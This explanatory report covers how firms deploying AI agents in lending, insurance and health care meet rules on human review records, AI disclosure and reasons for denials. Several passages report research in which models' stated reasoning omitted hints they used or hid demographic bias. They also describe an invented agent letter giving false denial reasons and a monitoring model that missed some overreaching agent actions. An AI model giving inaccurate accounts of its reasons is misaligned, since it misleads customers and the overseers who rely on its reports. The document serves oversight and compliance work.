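FINRA's rule on reviewing messages is the best starting point. Evidence of review must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action the firm took on a significant problem. The rule also states that "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". By the same reasoning, a log entry showing only that an approval window appeared would not be sufficient. For transactions, the rule requires only written evidence of the principal's review.

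A bare statement of human approval proves little. The OCC, for example, prepared its framework with the help of AI and states in a footnote that a human reviewed, edited and approved it, but doesn't give the person's name, the date or the changes. That is acceptable for a public document that the agency stands behind, but an insurer that recorded its settlements this way couldn't show an examiner who approved each one, when, or what they changed.

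For a settlement above the agent's $5,000 limit, a useful record might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Reviewer and authority | Handler 318, who may approve up to $10,000 |
| Proposed call | `settle_claim`, $6,300 |
| What the reviewer saw | The invoice and the estimate, with a hash of each |
| Times | Opened at 10:02:10, decided at 10:06:45 |
| Decision and reason | Reduced to $6,000 because the invoice charged twice for paint |
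| Call actually sent | `settle_claim`, $6,000 |

The first and last rows are easy to forget. An examiner needs the handler's own limit to tell whether the approval was valid, and a record of the final call is needed to show that the agent paid what the handler approved. The host should attach the approval to the exact inputs and ask for approval again if the model changes them.

Individual review times are weak evidence, because a reviewer who steps away with a record open appears to have spent longer reading it. Review times are more useful across many records. If one handler approved 400 settlements in an hour, a manager can see the problem even when no single record looks suspicious. Changes and refusals are stronger evidence that the reviewer was reading.

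The quality of human review matters under both EU and British law. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Britain's 2025 data law uses the phrase "meaningful human involvement". A lender whose staff approve every recommendation within seconds would struggle to meet either standard.

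### Reviewing fewer calls

Settling one car claim takes six tool calls, and most of them only read data. A handler who must approve all six learns to approve without reading, and no single call shows whether the settlement makes sense. An agent working at 4 a.m. would have to wait for the office to open. Reviewing every call can also shift blame unfairly, since a handler who had 20 seconds for each one will appear in the record as the person who approved the mistake.

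Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the agent settles 3,000 claims a month and gets 30 of them wrong. If handlers spend five minutes on every claim, they need 250 hours, and at the 30% miss rate from Wolfe's rarest condition they overlook 9 of the errors. If they instead spend 20 minutes on each of the 300 riskiest claims, such as those from new repair shops, they need 100 hours. Suppose 24 of the bad claims are among those 300, so that 8% of the claims handlers see are wrong. At a miss rate of 16%, they overlook about 4. With the 6 bad claims that were not selected, about 10 errors go through, almost the same as when handlers review every claim.

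This depends on good selection, which may miss a new kind of error that looks ordinary. Random audits can catch such errors, but small audits often miss rare ones. If 1% of claims are settled wrongly, an auditor who samples 60 claims has a 55% chance of finding no errors. With 300 claims, that chance falls to 5%.

The insurer can slip a few deliberately wrong settlements into the handlers' queue and count how many they catch. Airport security uses the same method, projecting images of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags. The method measures the handlers' performance directly and means they see errors more often. The insurer has to make sure that the planted settlements can't trigger a payment.

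A second model can review an agent's tool calls and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. Anthropic built such a system to replace many of Claude Code's permission requests. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewing model wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. It may do better than a tired human, but a 17% miss rate is too high for irreversible payments.

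The insurer can hold each payment for a day so that a handler can cancel it, instead of asking for approval first. Similarly, brokers' rules require a firm's procedures for changing a customer's address to include a confirmation from the customer, a notice to the customer or some other follow-up that the firm can document. The customer knows whether the change is right and has no reason to approve it without checking.

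The rules let brokers, banks and car insurers combine these methods with hard limits in the server. Health plans have less freedom, because a clinician must review every medical denial, not just a sample. They can still let the agent approve straightforward requests, which leaves clinicians more time for the rest. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans have had to answer most requests for advance approval of care within seven days, and urgent ones within 72 hours. A plan whose agent proposes 2,000 denials a week therefore needs enough clinicians to read 2,000 charts a week.

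## Telling customers about the AI and the reasons for a decision

When a health plan denies a request for care, it has to tell the patient why. Different laws determine whether it must also say that an AI agent summarized the chart. Either duty can arise without the other. An insurer may have to tell a claimant that its chat agent is an AI even if it pays the claim in full, and a bank owes a rejected loan applicant reasons even if people handled the whole application. A denial letter that prominently discloses the use of AI but gives only "company policy" as the reason would satisfy most disclosure laws and still be unlawful.

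### When a firm must disclose its AI

No general federal law requires a US bank, broker or insurer to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI agent. Some states require it in particular situations, and the EU and Britain have broader rules.

| Rule | What triggers notice | Who gives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, patient messages | Generative AI produces a message about a patient's health and no licensed provider reviews it | Hospital, clinic or physician's office | At the start of a letter or email, throughout a chat |
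| Texas, health care | AI used in relation to a health service or treatment | The provider of the care | By the first day of treatment, or as soon as possible in an emergency |
| Utah, consumer sales | The customer clearly asks whether it is a person or an AI | The business | When asked |
| Utah, licensed occupations | A high-risk exchange, such as medical advice based on health data | The license holder | At the start |
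| EU AI Act, Article 50 | An AI system interacts directly with people, unless that is obvious | The system's provider | By the first interaction |
| UK consumer law | The use of AI might affect the customer's decision | The business | No fixed moment |
| NAIC bulletin | AI affects consumers | The insurer | Depends on the stage of the insurance |
| Colorado, from January 1, 2027 | AI materially influences a decision about credit, insurance, health care and some other matters | The firm that uses the AI | Before use, and within 30 days of an adverse outcome |

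California's law on patient messages (Health and Safety Code 1339.75) has the most exact requirements. If a hospital's agent emails a patient about a lab result, the email must begin with a statement that generative AI produced it and explain how to reach a person. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills. It also exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed, so even a quick review by a nurse removes the labeling requirement.

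Texas has two laws on telling patients about AI. Since September 2025, a practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis has had to tell the patient. A broader law, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure when AI is used in relation to treatment, even if the use is obvious. It seems to cover an agent that only prepares chart summaries. Most of the section containing this rule concerns government agencies, but lawyers generally read its health care clause as covering private providers too.

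In Utah, a bank's AI agent must answer truthfully when a customer asks whether it is human, but a customer who never asks may never find out. A stricter rule covers occupations that the state's commerce department licenses, such as medicine. A separate department licenses insurance producers, so the rule appears not to cover them.

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, advises businesses to disclose an AI agent if dealing with one might affect people's decisions. It also warns them not to overstate the AI's role. A business is as responsible for its agent as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent, and a breach of consumer law can cost up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

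Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required the provider of a chatbot to make sure customers are told they are dealing with an AI. An insurer is the provider if it has a chatbot built and offers it under its own name. If it instead places a chatbot that carries a vendor's brand on its website, the vendor is the provider.

The NAIC (2023) model bulletin is vaguer. It says an insurer's AI program should include procedures for "notice to impacted consumers that AI Systems are in use" and for access to information suited to the stage of the insurance life cycle. It doesn't specify the wording, timing or channel of the notice. An insurer could plausibly comply with one sentence in its policy documents, though an examiner might ask whether a customer filing a claim two years later would remember it.

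### What changes on January 1, 2027

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces a broader 2024 act that never took effect, requires firms to notify consumers before using AI to materially influence an important decision. A prominent public notice near the transaction is enough. If the decision goes against the consumer, the firm has 30 days to describe the decision and the AI's part in it. It must also explain how to get the system's name, version, developer and data sources, correct errors, and ask for human review.

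Colorado's law makes allowances for all three industries. An insurer subject to the state's existing insurance law on algorithms counts as compliant in its insurance business, although the insurance commissioner may write new disclosure rules. Hospitals and health plans covered by HIPAA need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, but they have extra duties for decisions on financial assistance. A lender can use its federal denial notice if that notice also contains what Colorado requires.

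It is harder to tell when AI has influenced a human's decision. The attorney general's interim draft rules of October 6 presume influence when the reviewer saw the AI's output and the decision matched it. Crenshaw (2026) objects in a US Chamber of Commerce letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that this confuses correlation with causation, because a reviewer who independently agrees with an accurate tool would trigger the presumption. The criticism is fair, but the draft lets a firm rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review. The time, documents and reasons in a good approval record would provide that evidence.

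California's rules on automated decisions start the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only when software substantially replaces human judgment, and that they don't cover insurance. Businesses must give notice no later than when they collect the data, and the notice must explain how to opt out and how the business would decide if the customer did. California's privacy law also exempts much of the data covered by federal financial and health privacy laws, so many bank and hospital decisions will fall outside these rules.

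A separate Colorado act, described in the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, will require chatbot operators to tell users they are talking to an AI and prohibit them from presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services.

### When another company's assistant relays the message

These laws are mostly written as if the firm's own words reach the customer. But a claimant might ask a general-purpose assistant about claim C-20418. The assistant calls a tool on the insurer's MCP server, and the insurer's agent replies that it is an automated system, that it can offer $4,200 if an inspection finds no hidden damage, and that the claimant can phone a handler. The assistant then tells the claimant that the insurer will pay $4,200. The claimant knows that the assistant is an AI, but doesn't know that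 another AI made the offer, that the offer depends on an inspection, or that a handler is available by phone.

MCP can't prevent this. A server can mark part of a result as meant for the user, but the client controls what is displayed, and the model usually rewrites it. The server gets no confirmation of what the customer saw. Some assistants let a company show its own panel inside the conversation, which gives the insurer control of the wording, but this doesn't help customers using a voice assistant.

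The laws cope with this unevenly:

- Under Article 50, the insurer's agent arguably doesn't interact directly with the claimant. The assistant does, so its maker owes the notice, and the claimant gets a true notice about the wrong AI.
- In Utah, the claimant's question about whether a person made the offer goes to the assistant, which may never forward it.
- A California hospital that put the required statement in its message has a good argument that it complied, whatever the patient's app later did with the message.
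- Colorado's public notice must be reasonably accessible where consumers deal with the firm. A link on a website that the customer never opens may not qualify.

Notices tied to the customer relationship or the decision work better. A Texas hospital can give the patient a paper notice at the first visit. Colorado's notice after an adverse outcome goes to the consumer in writing, and the August draft of the rules would require firms to send it through two channels, such as email and post, if they have both.

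The assistant's maker may have its own duties. The CMA says, for example, that a service whose agent finds the cheapest deals should clearly disclose important information, such as how much of the market it searched. The law firm Ashurst notes that the CMA has also considered a personal agent that negotiates offers and switches providers for a consumer. Neither example settles whether an assistant must repeat another firm's notice.

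The insurer can send the offer and the notice directly to the claimant, by email or post, and require acceptance on its own page. It can also write the condition into the amount, as in "up to $4,200 after inspection", because a summary is probably less likely to drop it there than from a separate sentence. The insurer's log of the tool result proves what it sent, but not what the claimant read.

### Reasons for denying credit

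A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of a denial. Under Regulation B, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The reasons must be specific and the main ones behind the decision. Saying that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score is not enough.

Under the official commentary, the reasons must describe the factors that the lender actually considered, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. If a factor such as a bankruptcy leads to automatic denial, the lender must disclose it. If an application passes a scoring system but a reviewer then rejects it, the reasons must come from the review. An agent that requests a score and then weighs other evidence creates the same two stages, so a bank can't simply copy the reasons that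 came with the score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau once applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender must give specific reasons even when a complex model makes them hard to identify, as DS News reported. In 2023 it added that a lender may not rely on the checklist in the regulation's sample forms when the listed reasons don't fit, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023).

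CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the documents the agency withdrew on May 12, 2025. The statute, Regulation B and its commentary remain in force, and they require specific and accurate reasons whether or not a model is involved. A bank that claimed its model was too complicated to explain would therefore still have a weak defense. Enforcement may be less likely, though, because the CFPB no longer publicly holds the position it took in the circulars.

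Colorado may restore much of that position for its own residents. Under the August draft, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a firm would violate the law if it couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons for an adverse outcome. If a reason is based on an inference, the firm would have to disclose the inference and the data behind it. For example, a lender whose agent inferred unstable work from irregular deposits would have to disclose that inference and the deposit data.

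The draft would also require firms to name each source of personal data, including the original source behind a data broker. Crenshaw calls this infeasible and wants firms to list categories of sources instead. The objection is convincing for a broker's sources, which a bank may have no way to trace, but much weaker for the bank's direct sources, because an agent's tool calls already identify them.

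The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a second notice when a lender or insurer bases an adverse action wholly or partly on a consumer report. The firm must identify the agency that supplied the report, say that the agency did not make the decision, and tell consumers about their rights to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. If the firm used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that an action is based on a report only if the report was a necessary condition of the action, so the firm has to know what it would have decided without the report.

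### One denial that rests on four tool calls

In this invented case, a woman applies to a bank for a $12,000 loan that would cost $300 a month. The bank requires a credit score of at least 640, and total debt payments of no more than 43% of monthly income. Its agent makes four calls:

1. `get_application` returns the applicant's stated income of $5,000 a month and her 14 months in her current job.
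2. `get_credit_report` returns a score of 668 and existing debt payments of $1,560 a month.
3. `get_bank_statements` returns three months of statements, from which the agent calculates average deposits of $4,000.
4. `check_loan_policy` receives the score, an income of $4,000 and total payments of $1,860. It returns a ratio of 46.5% and a denial.

The agent then drafts a letter that cites her credit score and her short time in her job. Both reasons sound normal but are false. She met the credit score requirement, and the policy check never received the length of her employment.

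The bank can find the real reasons by changing one input at a time and repeating the last call. With her stated income of $5,000, the ratio falls to 37.2% and she qualifies. She also qualifies if her existing payments are $140 lower. A score of 800 doesn't change the decision.

Regulation B's sample form lists both "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "unable to verify income" as reasons for denying credit. An applicant could respond to the first by paying off a debt and to the second by sending proof of more income. Suppose the bank counted her income as $4,000 because it missed the part of her salary that her employer pays into an account at another bank. She would see the mistake only if the notice included the $4,000 figure. Regulation B doesn't require that figure, but including it costs the bank nothing.

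The same method determines whether the credit report matters under *Safeco*. Without the $1,560 from the report, the ratio would have been 7.5% and the bank would have approved the loan, so it also owes her the second notice.

| Call | Data that must survive | What the bank needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| `get_application` | Stated income; date the application was complete | Showing that the bank used a different income; meeting the 30-day deadline |
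| `get_credit_report` | The report as the agent read it | Identifying the agency, the score and the debts |
| `get_bank_statements` | The statements and the calculated average | Explaining the $4,000 |
| `check_loan_policy` | Every input, the result and the version of the rule | Stating the principal reason |

A trace with default settings would contain only the names of these four tools. The host may also have deleted the transcript by the time the bank has to explain the denial. If the bank only offers to provide its reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask for them and the bank has another 30 to answer, so its answer may come as late as 120 days after it received the application.

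EU law requires something close to this test. In February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the EU's highest court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied in an automated decision, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result.

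### Reasons from insurers and health plans

More than a dozen states have laws based on an older NAIC model that require insurers to give specific reasons, either automatically or on request, for adverse underwriting decisions such as refusing or canceling a policy. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires an insurer to notify a driver if it charges them more because of a credit report.

The NAIC's model law on unfair claims settlement practices calls for a prompt, reasonable and accurate explanation of a denial. California also requires the denial letter to list every basis for the denial that the insurer knows at the time, with the facts and the law or policy terms behind each. If the insurer's AI agent rejected the car claim because the damage was older than the policy, the letter would need to give the evidence of the damage's age and the clause that excludes earlier damage.

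A reason for a decision can be specific and accurate but still bad. Colorado's August draft illustrates its rules with a home insurance claim denied for two principal reasons, the claimant's past claims and a prediction of future claims based on location. Neither has much to do with whether the policy covers the damage. The draft says its examples don't imply that a firm may lawfully use such factors. An honest notice giving these reasons would mainly help the claimant sue.

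Health plans must disclose the most. When an employer's plan governed by federal benefits law denies a claim, it must give the specific reasons and the plan terms it relied on. It must also include any internal guideline it used, and the clinical explanation if it denied the care as medically unnecessary, or offer them free of charge. Medicare Advantage plans use a standard denial notice with a space for the specific reason. Since January 2026, they and several other kinds of plan have also had to give the patient's doctor a specific reason when they refuse advance approval for care other than drugs.

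A patient who appeals a decision by an employer's plan can also get free copies of documents "generated in the course of making the benefit determination", even if nobody relied on them. That wording dates from 2000, but it fits an agent's chart summary and discarded draft letters fairly well, and it may also cover the model's written reasoning. Where the law reserves the decision for a clinician, these documents could help the patient show that the agent made it.

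### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

In the loan example, ordinary code made the decision, so the bank could test it. If the agent had read the statements and declined the loan on its own judgment, the bank could most easily get a reason by asking the model, but experiments show why that is risky.

In Anthropic's 2025 tests, models answering exam questions often failed to mention hints they had used. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) tested hiring decisions, which are closer to loan decisions. They gave models identical résumés with names that suggested different races and sexes, and added realistic details about the employer. Interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of it. A lender whose agent behaved this way would give customers plausible reasons while breaking the law against credit discrimination.

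Asking a model what would change its answer doesn't work well either. Harry Mayne and colleagues (2025) had models make predictions from short lists of facts, such as whether a person had a high income, and then asked for the smallest change that would reverse each prediction. The models usually suggested changes too small to reverse it. A rejected applicant who followed such advice could pay off a debt and be rejected again. When the models weren't asked for the smallest change, they suggested changes much larger than necessary.

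William Walden (2026) asked reasoning models whether they had used a hint in the prompt. They often answered no, even when they were allowed to use the hint and the experiment showed that they had used it.

Other results are more encouraging. The research nonprofit METR found in 2025 that models almost always disclosed using a hint when it was complicated enough that they had to work through it in writing. An agent's written arithmetic on an applicant's income and debts may therefore be better evidence of its reasons than its general impression of the applicant. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to weigh the features of loans, apartments and other options in particular ways, and the models could then describe those weights fairly accurately. Further training made the descriptions more accurate.

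Mayne and colleagues (2026) give the best overall picture of how reliable models' explanations are. They tested 18 models on 7,000 altered cases about health, business and ethics, and found that a model's explanation of one answer helped an observer predict its answer to a similar case. A model's own explanation helped more than one written by a different model. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were badly misleading. At 5%, a lender that denies 10,000 applications a month and uses the model's explanations in its notices would send 500 misleading notices a month. Lending may differ from these tests, and the best current models are newer than those tested, but a lender would have to measure its own rate before relying on a lower one.

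### Notices that the agent drafts

Agents are better at writing fluent letters than at any other part of this work, but letters are also where mistakes are hardest to notice. Regulation B requires lenders to give their actual reasons, so a false reason violates it even if the lender would have rejected the applicant anyway.

It is safer to have the agent collect the facts and a coded rule or a person make the decision. If a rule decides, the program can select the reasons, and the model only puts them into plain words. If a person decides, the notice should state what that person relied on. But if the person relied mainly on the agent's recommendation, the bank still needs to find out why the model made it.

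A bank that lets the model decide can still test the result by rerunning the case with one fact changed, such as the income or the length of employment, and seeing which changes reverse the decision. Because a model may give a different answer each time, the bank has to run each version perhaps 20 times and compare the approval rates. Testing ten factors would take 220 runs, including 20 of the original case, which is practical for a denied mortgage but slow if the model makes many tool calls. The test also has to use the same model version and documents as the original decision, and it can miss factors that matter only in combination. The commentary to Regulation B accepts two methods of choosing reasons from a conventional scoring system, and others that produce similar results, but no federal guidance appears to approve a method for language models.

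Whichever method the bank uses, it can check each draft against the data before sending it. In the loan example, a simple program would block the false letter for citing the applicant's time in her job, because the policy check never received that fact. The program would need a second rule to catch the letter's use of her credit score as a reason, because the policy check did receive the score and she met the requirement.
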